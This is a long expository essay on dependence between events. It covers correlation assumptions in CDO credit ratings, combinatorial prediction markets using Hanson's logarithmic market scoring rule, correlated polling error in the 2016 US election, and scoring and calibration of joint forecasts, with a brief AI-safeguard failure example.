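Banks that modelled company debt often used the correlation between share prices as a stand-in for the correlation between defaults. This had no theoretical justification, but it gave them a number. The rating agencies could not do the same for mortgage-backed securities, which had no share prices. These securities had also hardly ever defaulted, so the agencies could learn little from how defaults clustered. Until February 2007 there was no market in standard tranches of them, so the agencies could not use market prices to infer what investors believed.

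So the agencies improvised their correlation figures, as MacKenzie describes. S&P used 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry. It had chosen that figure partly to keep its new model's ratings similar to those from its old rules of thumb. Moody's started from 0.22 for subprime mortgage securities, based on its own record of upgrades and downgrades, and added 0.1 for securities issued in the same year. Fitch relied on expert judgment and seems to have used 0.55. Its model worked through a deal one year at a time, which weakened the effect of any given correlation, so the higher figure was less strict than it looks.

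A correlation of 0.3 could seem cautious at the time, because an estimate from losses on pairs of US mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 gave an average of only 0.06. But national house prices had not fallen in those years, so the estimate did not capture how a nationwide fall could cause many pools to lose money together.

One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that with a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.3, CDOs made from mezzanine mortgage securities would not have been worth creating. If he was right, the correlation figure determined whether these CDOs existed, as well as what ratings they got.

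### What General Motors and Ford showed in 2005

On 5 May 2005 S&P cut its ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Neither company had defaulted, but the news disrupted a popular trade in which hedge funds sold insurance on the junior tranches of standard pools of company debt and bought it on the mezzanine tranches. Gains and losses on the two sides roughly cancelled out if the whole pool became safer or riskier. But trouble at one or two companies threatened the junior tranche while leaving the mezzanine one almost untouched. When a large fund got out of the trade, prices moved against the others and they tried to get out too.

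Traders described such moves in terms of implied correlation, the value of ρ that makes the model reproduce a tranche's market price. On the junior tranche, it fell from 20–25% to 10–15%, and some dealers' models produced negative numbers, according to GlobalCapital's *Plummeting Implied Correlation Skewers Dealer CDO Valuations*. MacKenzie and Spears report that on some days no correlation value made the standard models match the market prices.

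There were earlier signs of trouble. In the standard model, ρ is a property of the pool, so the prices of all its tranches should imply the same value. In practice they never did, and the most senior tranche always implied a higher value than the mezzanine ones. Modellers called this the correlation skew and adjusted for it. The 2005 episode showed that the skew could also change sharply, and that people who had hedged against a general change in credit risk could still lose a lot of money from changes in correlation.

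The 2005 episode was a poor warning of what came next, though. The implied correlation of the junior tranche fell in 2005 because investors were worried about particular companies, while in 2007 and 2008 they feared that everything would fail together. The 2005 figures were also prices rather than measurements of how often companies default together, and they moved partly because so many funds had made the same bet. Most banks kept using the same model after the 2005 episode.

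### How the ratings compared with events

In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those initially rated AAA, according to figures that Coval and colleagues collected. Of 30 AAA tranches from such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 ended up rated junk. Fitch's historical ten-year default rate for AAA company bonds was 0.19%. But a downgrade is a revised forecast, not a default, so comparing the downgrades with that default rate does not test calibration.

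The constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a product similar to the CDO, allows a more direct comparison. It used investors' money to back a much larger amount of insurance against company defaults, and increased its bets after losses. UBS issued one in March 2007 that insured only financial firms, and Moody's rated it Aaa, its top grade. It defaulted that November. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) reports that the rating required the modelled chance of default within a year to be below 1 in 250,000. A forecast that low gets a log score above 12 if the default happens, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of 10%.

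One default cannot establish a default rate, but it is very hard to reconcile with odds of 250,000 to 1. Gordy and Willemann found that the Moody's and S&P models would have given a very low probability to default insurance costing as much as it did in late 2007, although it had reached similar levels in 2002. The press had reported a coding error in the Moody's model, but Gordy and Willemann's conclusions appeared to hold regardless. CPDO ratings failed for a different reason than CDO ratings did. A CPDO had no tranches, and the models understated how much the price of default insurance could move.

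### Was correlation the culprit?

Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009), which ran in *Wired* that February under the headline "The Formula that Killed Wall Street", argued that Li's copula had become so entrenched and so profitable that people largely ignored warnings about its limits. According to figures that MacKenzie and Spears cite, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG together lost about $115 billion on CDOs made from asset-backed securities.

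The marginal probabilities were also wrong, which complicates this account. In the worked example, doubling the correlation from 0.20 raises the tranche's chance of losing money from 2.3% to 5.8%. Doubling each loan's default probability to 10% raises it to about 12%, and doubling both raises it to 16%. The agencies estimated default rates for subprime mortgage securities from records that began in the 1990s and came almost entirely from periods of rising house prices. They also assumed that these securities would default less often than company bonds with the same rating.

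Meanwhile the loans were getting worse. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, and more borrowers took out mortgages with little or no proof of income, according to Coval and colleagues. They list higher default rates, lower recoveries and higher correlations as reasons for the losses, and say the CDO-squared structure magnified the effects of all three.

The agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three agencies. They wrote a simple Gaussian copula simulation that reproduced the agency's model fairly well. But on average, the agency let the AAA tranche make up 12.1 percentage points more of the CDO than its model allowed. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, it allowed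 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%.

Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments didn't reflect good judgment about things the model left out. Neither the manager's experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the agency's published AAA default standard, and most met only the AA standard. They estimate that the AAA tranches would have earned BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standards. This is the best quantitative evidence against blaming the copula alone, but it doesn't rule out the copula as a cause, because the model that the agency overrode had weak inputs of its own.

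The banks that created CDOs paid the agencies for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. They also had free copies of the agencies' software and could use them to redesign a deal until it passed. Moody's got 44% of its revenue from structured finance in 2006. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee blamed the inaccurate ratings on the drive for market share and pressure from investment banks, along with inaccurate models and inadequate resources. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts.

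Incentives are only part of the explanation. When S&P chose 0.3 in 2001, subprime mortgage securities typically made up only 30% to 40% of the pools, and MacKenzie found no sign that anyone at the time clearly foresaw how much the number would matter. Greed better explains why nobody raised it later, when the pools had become much less varied.

Some modellers used the formula despite their doubts, whereas Salmon's account suggests that people trusted it too much. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight bank and hedge-fund modellers before the crash. Of the five who gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. One called it "fundamentally flawed". They used it partly because everyone else did and partly because of how banks paid their traders. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted the expected profit to count towards that year's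 bonus. Accountants were much more likely to allow this if the valuation came from the market's standard model than if it came from another model, even a better one.

These modellers mostly worked on company debt. Their desks lost money in the crisis, sometimes about a billion dollars, but not enough to make a large bank fail. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which the agencies had mostly rated with simpler kinds of models that predated Li's paper. MacKenzie and Spears therefore think it quite wrong to focus on Li. They put more weight on the two-stage ratings and on default data from good years.

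That seems right, but correlation still played an important secondary role. The agencies could not have justified turning BBB securities into mostly AAA ones without assuming a modest correlation. Banks also exploited the correlation figure once it was public. Two interviewees described running optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still get large AAA tranches. High yields usually mean that investors see high risk, so these programs were in effect searching for risks that the ratings missed. Using models that assumed modest correlation therefore helped make defaults highly correlated.

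### Why one crash cannot settle the argument

The default rate in a crash is not enough to determine the three unknowns in Vasicek's formula, which are the default probability, the correlation between loans and the state of the economy. Suppose that 20% of the loans in a large pool default. The default probability could have been 5%, with either a correlation of 0.20 and an economy 2.0 standard deviations below average, or a correlation of 0.40 and an economy 1.6 standard deviations below. It could also have been 10%, with a correlation of 0.20 and an economy 1.2 standard deviations below.

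More data of the same kind would help with that, but a deeper problem is that a model can be nearly right about each loan and badly wrong about a tranche. Suppose that 4% of loans default in normal times and 24% default if house prices fall across the country, and that the chance of such a fall is 5%. Each loan's default probability is then $0.95 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 24\% = 5\%$. A modeller who assumes that national house prices never fall will estimate 4%, which is only slightly too low. But the modeller will also treat defaults as independent, although their correlation is 0.04. For a very large pool, the modeller will therefore conclude that a tranche protected against the first 20% of losses cannot lose money, when it has a 5% chance of doing so.

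A single mistake about house prices made both the estimated probabilities of individual defaults and the estimated dependence between them wrong. The two errors caused the damage in combination, so it makes little sense to argue over which one was responsible.

Griffin and Tang compare deals that went through the same crash, so they can link the adjustments to worse results, though they can't say how the AAA tranches would have done if house prices had held up. The survival of the company-debt desks suggests that the copula alone was not enough to cause a catastrophe, although company debt did not suffer the same shock as mortgages. In *Common Failings* (2006), Das, Duffie and colleagues call hidden common causes of default "frailty". They developed tests for it using US company defaults from 1979 to 2004, but subprime mortgages had no comparable history to test.

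### What forecasters can take from this

A credit rating is a forecast about one security, so even perfectly calibrated ratings would not have shown investors how likely their securities were to default together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) describe many structured securities as "economic catastrophe bonds", which default only in severe economic conditions. A company bond may default because of bad luck at one company, while a senior CDO tranche is likely to default when many other investments are also failing. The two can have the same marginal probability of default, but an investor who owns a hundred senior tranches is much more likely to lose everything at once than one who owns a hundred company bonds.

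Correlations measured in quiet years can also mislead in any field. If a common cause never struck during the period on record, the events will look nearly independent, and more data from that period will only make people more confident that they are. It is usually more useful to name the possible common cause and ask for two forecasts, one in case it happens and one in case it doesn't. For mortgages, that would have meant asking how many would default if house prices fell nationally, and then how likely such a fall was. It is also better to avoid dividing the work as the agencies did. If one team forecasts the separate events and another combines them, somebody has to check whether the separate forecasts rely on the same assumption.

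However, both the marginal forecasts and the joint forecast were bad before the crash, so it can't show how much harm an error in dependence does alone. Vasicek's formula also doesn't transfer neatly to AI risks. It relies on having thousands of similar loans, so that luck specific to each loan averages out and a single correlation can describe every pair. A set of AI risk questions might contain ten quite different events, with no market prices from which to infer their correlations and no reason to expect every pair to have the same one.

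Finally, the banks could consult the rating models when choosing which loans went into the pools, so the models could influence the pools they rated, whereas an earthquake forecast has no effect on the earthquake. Forecasts about AI safeguards fall somewhere in between, because an attacker who knows how developers test a system can look for requests that the tests missed.

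## Markets for combinations of events, 2002 to 2015

The agencies that rated mortgage CDOs had no market prices from which to infer how defaults would cluster. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already proposed a general way to create such prices in a 2002 working paper, later published as *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). He wanted a single market where people could bet on any combination of outcomes.

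An ordinary prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as a probability, so 75 cents means 75%. Suppose contracts on rain on Monday and rain on Tuesday each cost 50 cents. Like the separate failure rates of the three safeguards, these prices don't determine the probability of rain on both days, and a trader who knows that wet days tend to come in pairs has no contract for betting on that pattern.

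The organizers could add a contract that pays if it rains on both days. But *M* yes-or-no events have $2^M$ possible patterns of outcomes, and contracts on most of those patterns would attract no traders. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they lack that information, nobody will take the other side of the bet. So he proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price on every combination, and a patron to cover its losses.

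### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The program stores a probability for every full pattern of outcomes. Anyone can change these probabilities at any time, and is later rewarded or charged according to how the change affected the log score. If a trader moves the probability of pattern *i* from $p_i$ to $p_i'$ and that pattern then happens, the trader receives

$$b \ln\frac{p_i'}{p_i},$$

which is negative if the trader had lowered the probability. The patron chooses *b*, an amount of money. A larger *b* means larger rewards, and also that traders must risk more to move a price. Because the log score is proper, traders maximize their expected profit by moving the probabilities to what they believe.

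The same rule also works as a price list. Let $q_i$ be the number of contracts sold so far that pay $1 if pattern *i* happens. The cost function and the prices are

$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_j e^{q_j/b}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i} = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

A trader whose purchases change the totals from $q$ to $q'$ pays $C(q')-C(q)$. The prices are always positive and add up to 1, so they form a complete joint distribution. The program calculates the price of any event, such as rain on Tuesday, by adding the prices of all the patterns in which the event happens.

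### A bet on Tuesday if Monday is wet

Suppose *A* is rain on Monday, *B* is rain on Tuesday, and *b* is $100. Each of the four possible combinations starts at 25%. A trader who thinks rain on Monday makes rain on Tuesday more likely raises the probability of *B* given *A* from 50% to 80%.

| Pattern | Price before | Price after | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 25% | 40% | +$47.00 |
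| Rain on Monday only | 25% | 10% | −$91.63 |
| Rain on Tuesday only | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| No rain | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The joint price of *A* and *B* rises from 25% to 40%, while the price of *A* stays at 50%. If Monday is dry, the bet is canceled. The value of the cost function doesn't change, so the trader pays nothing up front but must be able to cover a loss of $91.63.

Hanson proved that with three or more possible patterns, only the logarithmic rule always leaves the price of *A* unchanged after a bet like this. In a market based on the quadratic rule behind the Brier score, the same change to the conditional probability would lower the price of rain on Monday to about 46%, even though the trader had expressed no opinion about Monday.

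The price of rain on Tuesday has gone up to 65%. If the trader also lowers the probability of rain on Tuesday after a dry Monday from 50% to 20%, Tuesday's price returns to 50%. Both single-day prices are then back where they started, so two separate markets would have shown no change, but the price of rain on both days has risen from 25% to 40%.

The trader could lose $91.63 on either of these two bets but not on both, because Monday is either wet or dry. A crude accounting system would still make the trader set aside $183.26. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) treats this as a serious practical problem, since people who make many conditional bets would soon run out of money to trade with.

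### What the patron can lose

Suppose that many people trade, one after another, and pattern *x* happens. Each receives *b* times the logarithm of the new probability of *x* divided by the previous one. When these payments are added together, all the intermediate probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} b\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{p_{t-1}(x)} = b\ln\frac{p_T(x)}{p_0(x)} \le b \ln\frac{1}{p_0(x)}.$$

The final step holds because no probability exceeds 1. With *M* yes-or-no events and a uniform start, $p_0(x)$ is $2^{-M}$, so the patron can lose at most

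$$b \ln 2^M = bM\ln 2.$$

For ten events and a *b* of $100, the patron could lose up to $693, however many people trade. Ten separate markets with the same *b* could lose up to $69.31 each, for the same total. The patron therefore gets prices for every combination without risking a larger loss. However, the same $693 is spread more thinly, because it rewards people for getting 1,023 independent numbers right instead of ten.

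### Too many outcomes to price

A program that lists every pattern of outcomes can handle about 20 related yes-or-no events, according to Sun and colleagues. Thirty events have more than a billion patterns. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that exact pricing under Hanson's rule is #P-hard, even with severe limits on what people can bet on. #P problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Pricing resembles counting because the program must add up all the patterns in which an event happens. The result concerns the worst case, and three ways around it had some success.

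One approach is to restrict the bets. Chen, Goel and Pennock showed in *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments* how to price some popular kinds of bet on knockout tournaments exactly. This approach suits sport, where everyone knows that a team must win its semi-final to win the final, but it helps little with a miscellaneous list of world events.

Another approach is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend directly on which others. If each of ten events depends only on the one before it, 19 numbers specify the whole joint distribution, instead of the 1,023 needed in general. The method of Sun and colleagues sorts the events into overlapping clusters and stores each trader's holdings in the same form as the prices. The computation grows steeply with cluster size, but only modestly with the number of events if the clusters stay small.

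The drawback is that every missing line in the diagram is an assumption that two events are independent once the events between them are known. Pennock (2012), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, worked out which bets fit a given diagram. Other bets need new lines, which make the clusters larger and the prices slower to compute. A market like this can measure a link that its designers thought to include, but it is much less useful for finding a common cause that nobody suspected.

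The remaining option is to approximate. Hanson warned in 2003 that approximation could turn the patron into a "money pump", because traders might find a pattern in the errors and exploit it indefinitely. He suggested using several overlapping market makers, each exact within its own small part of the market and each with a limit on how much it could lose. Traders or the system itself could profit by removing any inconsistencies between the market makers.

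Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, describe WiseQ, a working market for combinations of election outcomes. It had separate prices for Florida, for Ohio and for the two states as a pair. The price of a Republican win in Florida should equal the sum of the prices of the two pair outcomes in which Republicans win Florida. When it did not, the program made trades to close the gap. This method left some inconsistencies but could quote prices almost instantly. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, later aimed to remove all the inconsistencies, on the theory that typical cases are much easier than the worst ones.

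### From basketball to science forecasting

In March 2010, Yahoo launched Predictalot, a game played for points on the US men's college basketball tournament. Decision Science News' *Predict a lot (and that’s an understatement)* (2010) put the number of possible outcomes at 9.2 quintillion, or $2^{63}$. Players could bet that Duke would go further than UNC, or that every team in the final four would have a name starting with U. The program approximated the prices. Pennock's *announcing Predictalot! (and we mean alot)* (2010) was written at the launch, so it does not report how many people played or how accurate the odds turned out to be.

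DAGGRE was the first serious attempt to forecast world events this way. Hanson and his colleagues at George Mason ran it from September 2011 to May 2013, and IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for it. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports about 300 users a month and about 100 questions at a time.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that users could assume an answer to one question and see every other estimate change to match. A later post there, *Announcing*, indicates that DAGGRE added this feature only late in its run. Even then, users could make conditional forecasts only about questions in the same cluster.

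SciCast replaced DAGGRE in January 2014. It had the same funder and focused on science and technology, with questions such as when someone would demonstrate a graphene-based nano-antenna. In *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, Twardy (2018) counts 10,000 participants, 1,200 variables and 130,000 probabilities over 540 days. Participants averaged only about 13 forecasts each, and the total does not separate conditional forecasts from ordinary ones.

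On 619 completed questions, SciCast's average error was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss, which is an undemanding baseline. The error was 0.1 with cash-like prizes for accuracy. The scale fits Brier's original score, though it would also fit the plain gap between forecast and outcome. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testers found SciCast up to 40% better than existing benchmarks, but it doesn't name them. Twardy's figures score the questions one at a time, so they don't measure the quality of SciCast's joint forecasts.

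### The best evidence on joint bets

WiseQ ran for seven weeks before the 2012 US elections, also for points, and its designers published much more about how people traded. They report that 437 people made 3,137 trades, and that more than a third of them bet on at least one combination. Combinations of election results made up about 17% of purchases, by the paper's counts. The most popular combination, Democratic wins in both Virginia and Wisconsin, attracted 1,900 points, while bets on the national winner attracted 43,663.

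People bought 514 different bets, and 261 of them had only one buyer. A market that had to match traders with one another would have struggled to fill those orders, which supports Hanson's case for an automated market maker.

WiseQ's prices could differ a lot from what independence would imply. On 4 October it gave Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, a chance of just over 11% of winning all three of Florida, Ohio and Virginia. Its other prices that day implied that his chances in the three states averaged 36%. If the states had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been at most about 5%.

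Dudík and colleagues scored WiseQ's joint forecasts on all 1,275 pairs of states (counting Washington, DC as a state). They compared them with forecasts from PredictWise, which combined polls, betting prices and a statistical model, but forecast each state separately. They derived pair forecasts from PredictWise in two ways. The first method treated the states as independent. The second ranked the states and assumed that a candidate who won any state would also win every state ranked as safer for him, which is the strongest positive dependence the single-state forecasts allow. The second method consistently beat the first, and WiseQ had a better average log score than either.

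However, the traders don't deserve all the credit, because WiseQ's designers had built positive dependence between states into the opening prices, which were already very accurate for the presidential races. The 1,275 pairs also came from a single election night, when one national swing could affect every state.

Dudík and colleagues tested the value of linking the bets more directly with a simulation. They replayed people's trades in a linked market and in a set of independent ones, after choosing the best *b* for each. By the log score, the linked market did better on all three groups of bets. By the quadratic score, it did clearly better only on the races for Congress and governor, and slightly worse on the presidential ones. They find this difference unsurprising because their market maker optimizes the log score. The simulation assumes that people would have made the same trades in a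 different market.

### Do people want to bet on combinations?

A sceptic could say that people in these trials mostly ignored the enormous range of joint bets available to them. WiseQ's numbers partly support this, since most people bet on single races and the most popular combinations were rather obvious groups of swing states. A market can have a price for every combination of outcomes even when very few of those prices reflect anyone's considered opinion.

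The reply is that the interface and the incentives were at fault. WiseQ's menu built the bet and wrote it out as a sentence, and a third of its traders used combinations, a decent share for an unfamiliar kind of bet. The half of users with the highest returns put a larger share of their points into combinations, though the pattern was not strong. DAGGRE, by contrast, let people link only some of its questions.

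SciCast provides the best evidence about incentives. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), in *SciCast*, found that small payments for activity caused large spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. In November 2014 SciCast began a four-month accuracy contest, offering the top 15 participants $2,250 each to spend at Amazon and the next 135 participants $225 each. Twardy reports lower error with prizes, which suggests that the contest helped, although the questions may also have been easier. But these results concern forecasting in general and don't show that better rewards would lead people to make more joint forecasts.

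People won't fill in a joint distribution just because the software lets them. But a fair number of ordinary users made joint bets on WiseQ, where the software made it easy, so low use of a clumsier system is weak evidence about what people are able to judge.

Hanson's rule also makes bets on rare joint failures unattractive, and a better menu would not fix this. In the earlier example of three AI safeguards with a common cause, multiplying the marginals gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail, but the correct figure is 2.6%. With *b* at $100, a trader who corrects this error wins about $326 if all three fail and loses about $2.50 otherwise. The expected profit is about $6, but the trader loses money 97 times out of 100. A trader who correctly moves an ordinary question from 50% to 70% has an expected profit of about $8 and makes money seven times out of ten. In a contest that lasts a few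 months, most traders who were right about the probability of the rare failure would lose money.

### Why the trials ended

WiseQ closed when the election it covered ended. SciCast replaced DAGGRE, then lost its main funding when IARPA's programme finished in June 2015. Its organizers hoped to reopen it that autumn with a new sponsor, but it was still closed in January 2016.

Hanson's design needs a sponsor willing to pay for information, because the market maker is expected to lose money. Betting with real money would have given traders a stronger motive, but in 2003 Hanson thought anti-gambling laws were probably the main barrier to wider use of such markets. SciCast's forecasters played mainly for points, and its survival depended on a single government agency. Commercial exchanges such as Kalshi later offered combination bets for real money, but they needed to make a profit from them.

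## Learning to score joint forecasts, 2008 to 2024

Just before the US presidential election of November 2016, well-known forecasters working from much the same polls gave Donald Trump chances of winning that ranged from 1% to 29%. Sam Wang wrote on his site, the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), that all the sites that averaged polls found similar margins between Trump and Hillary Clinton. The forecasters disagreed mainly about how far the polls could be wrong in the same direction everywhere.

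This mattered because candidates win the presidency state by state, and Clinton had modest leads in several large states. If the polling errors in those states were independent, she would probably lose a few of them and still win overall, but a shared error of several points could lose her all of them. Wang allowed for a shared error of less than one percentage point. By his account, the uncertainty at Nate Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, corresponded to about four points. In a comment under the Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, Wang explained that his snapshot of the polls treated the states' errors as uncorrelated, and that his prediction then added a national swing. That swing was so small that the errors in his prediction were still nearly independent.

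The polls did share an error. Trump won five states where Clinton had led in the polling averages. According to Votamatic, forecaster Drew Linzer's site, her leads were 2 points in Florida and North Carolina, 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 7 in Michigan.

| Forecaster | Trump's chance of winning | Log score for the national result | Average Brier score over the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 1.2 | 0.066 |
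| New York Times | 15% | 1.9 | 0.076 |
| PredictWise | 11% | 2.2 | 0.076 |
| Huffington Post | 1.7% | 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 4.6 | 0.077 |

Wang called 46 states and Washington, DC correctly, more than any other forecaster examined in BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016). His average Brier score over the states was almost the same as the New York Times's, even though the Times had given Trump fifteen times as high a chance of winning the election as Wang had.

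The morning after the vote, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had got the size of the correlated error wrong by a factor of five. In a later post for the Princeton Election Consortium, he said that he had set the figure in May and neglected to revisit it. Changing one line of code to allow for a two-point error would have cut Clinton's election-eve chance from 93%, the figure he gave in that post, to 68%. A rough calculation using Clinton's lead gives similar results. Her lead was 1.1 points, measured as how far all the polls would have to move to produce a tie. If the shared error is normally distributed, she wins 93% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.75 points and 71% of the time with one of 2 points.

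One national result can't show that 29% was the right probability. A larger shared error also makes each state less certain, so Wang's mistake wasn't purely about dependence. A candidate who trails by 2 points in a state has a 2% chance of winning it if the standard deviation of the error is 1 point, and a 31% chance if the standard deviation is 4 points.

In *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2018) modelled support for each party as an infection that spreads between states. They ran their 2016 forecast with uncorrelated and with correlated noise, and correlation made Trump about four times as likely to win. FiveThirtyEight's figures show why the effect can be so large. On election morning it gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*. Multiplying these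 as if the states were independent gives a 0.8% chance that he would win all three, but the same figures are compatible with any chance up to 16.5%.

### Splitting the log score in two

A joint forecast gives a probability to every pattern of outcomes, so the log score applies directly to the pattern that happened. If a forecaster gives two outcomes *x* and *y* the marginal probabilities $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(y)$, and the joint probability $q(x,y)$, then

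$$-\ln q(x,y) = \underbrace{-\ln q_1(x) - \ln q_2(y)}_{\text{marginal terms}}\ \underbrace{-\ln\frac{q(x,y)}{q_1(x)\,q_2(y)}}_{\text{dependence term}}.$$

The marginal terms are the ordinary log scores for the two questions. The dependence term is zero for anyone who treats the events as independent. It is negative on average, which improves the score, for anyone who correctly forecasts how the events depend on each other.

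In the common-cause example, the filter and the monitor each fail on 10% of harmful requests and fail together on 3.6%. One forecaster has the correct joint distribution. Another has the correct marginals but multiplies them.

| What happens | How often | Log score if treated as independent | Log score of the correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 3.6% | 4.61 | 3.33 |
| Only one fails | 12.8% | 2.41 | 2.75 |
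| Neither fails | 83.6% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Average | | 0.650 | 0.622 |

Treating the two safeguards as independent worsens the log score by about 0.028 nats per request. (A nat is the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms.) This penalty is slightly larger than the 0.021 nats for forecasting a 5% risk of failure instead of 10% for one safeguard.

The penalty is still hard to see in a short record. The correct forecast scores worse whenever only one safeguard fails, and the gap between the two forecasters' scores varies a lot from one request to the next. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 360 requests.

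### The energy and variogram scores

Weather forecasters often can't use the log score, because their joint forecasts come as a handful of simulated outcomes and not as a formula for the probability of each one. They mostly use the energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced. If *y* is the list of values that occurred, and *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast, the score is

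$$\mathrm{ES} = E\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where the bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. The first part is the average distance between the simulated outcomes and the real one. The second part gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster who is honestly uncertain doesn't do better by pretending to be sure. Lower is better, and the score is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score.

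Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to pick up errors in dependence more clearly. It looks at the gaps between pairs of values:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p - E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are usually all 1, and *p* is usually 0.5 or 1. If temperatures in two towns tend to move together, the gap between them is usually small, and a forecast that treats them as independent predicts gaps that are too large. The score is proper but not strictly proper. An otherwise correct forecast that makes every town five degrees too warm gets all the gaps right, so it scores as well as the true distribution.

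Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013 that the energy score was poor at detecting errors in dependence, which made people wary of it. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated their experiment with two normally distributed quantities. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score got only 5% worse, while the variogram score got about 25% worse. Ziel and Berk argued that such percentages are a bad guide because they don't show how large the change is relative to the random variation in the score. On a test that takes this variation into account, the energy score did about as well as the competing scores.

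The example of the filter and the monitor supports them. With failures coded as 1 and successes as 0, treating the two as independent makes the expected energy score 0.5% worse and the expected variogram score 2.4% worse. Yet with either score, it takes about 670 requests for the expected gap between the forecasts to reach twice its standard error. For two yes-or-no events, both scores separate these forecasts only by how often exactly one safeguard fails. The log score also distinguishes both failing from neither failing, so it needs only about half as many requests.

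The choice is less clear with more variables. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, found in simulations based on commodity prices, currencies and interest rates that the variogram score with *p* = 0.5 beat the energy score. Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested five common scores against 19 kinds of forecasting error to find where each is reliable. It makes sense to choose a score based on the error one is worried about. For a few yes-or-no events, the log score is the natural choice.

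Scoring forecasts only on the occasions when a disaster happened rewards scaremongering. A forecaster who always gives a 100% chance of triple failure gets a perfect score on every request where all three safeguards failed. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) introduces joint scores that avoid it, intended for floods and similar events in which several moderate hazards combine to do great damage. One method treats all harmless outcomes as equivalent but still scores every occasion, so false alarms count against the forecaster.

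### Checking a joint forecast for calibration

Scores rank forecasters against one another, so even the best-scoring forecaster in a group may be poor. Calibration checks compare forecast probabilities with how often the outcomes occur. For a single quantity such as the next day's temperature, forecasters usually record the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, 5% of outcomes fall in the bottom 5% of the forecast, another 5% fall in the next 5%, and so on, so a histogram of the percentiles is flat.

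With several quantities there is no obvious order in which to rank outcomes. In 2008 Gneiting and colleagues introduced a multivariate rank histogram, which ranks the real outcome among the simulated ones. Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, generalized it in two steps. They first calculate $H(y)$, the probability that the forecast gave to every quantity being at or below its actual value. They then find the percentile of that number within the range of values that the forecast itself would produce:

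$$u = K_H(H(y)), \qquad K_H(w) = P\big(H(X)\le w\big).$$

For example, suppose a forecaster treats two quantities as independent, and their outcomes fall at the 20th and 30th percentiles of their forecasts. Then $H(y) = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. For two independent quantities, $K_H(w) = w - w\ln w$, so $u = K_H(0.06)$ is about 0.23. If the quantities really are independent, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they always move together, *u* falls below 0.05 about 9% of the time and above 0.95 about 16% of the time, even though the forecasts for each quantity look perfectly calibrated on their own.

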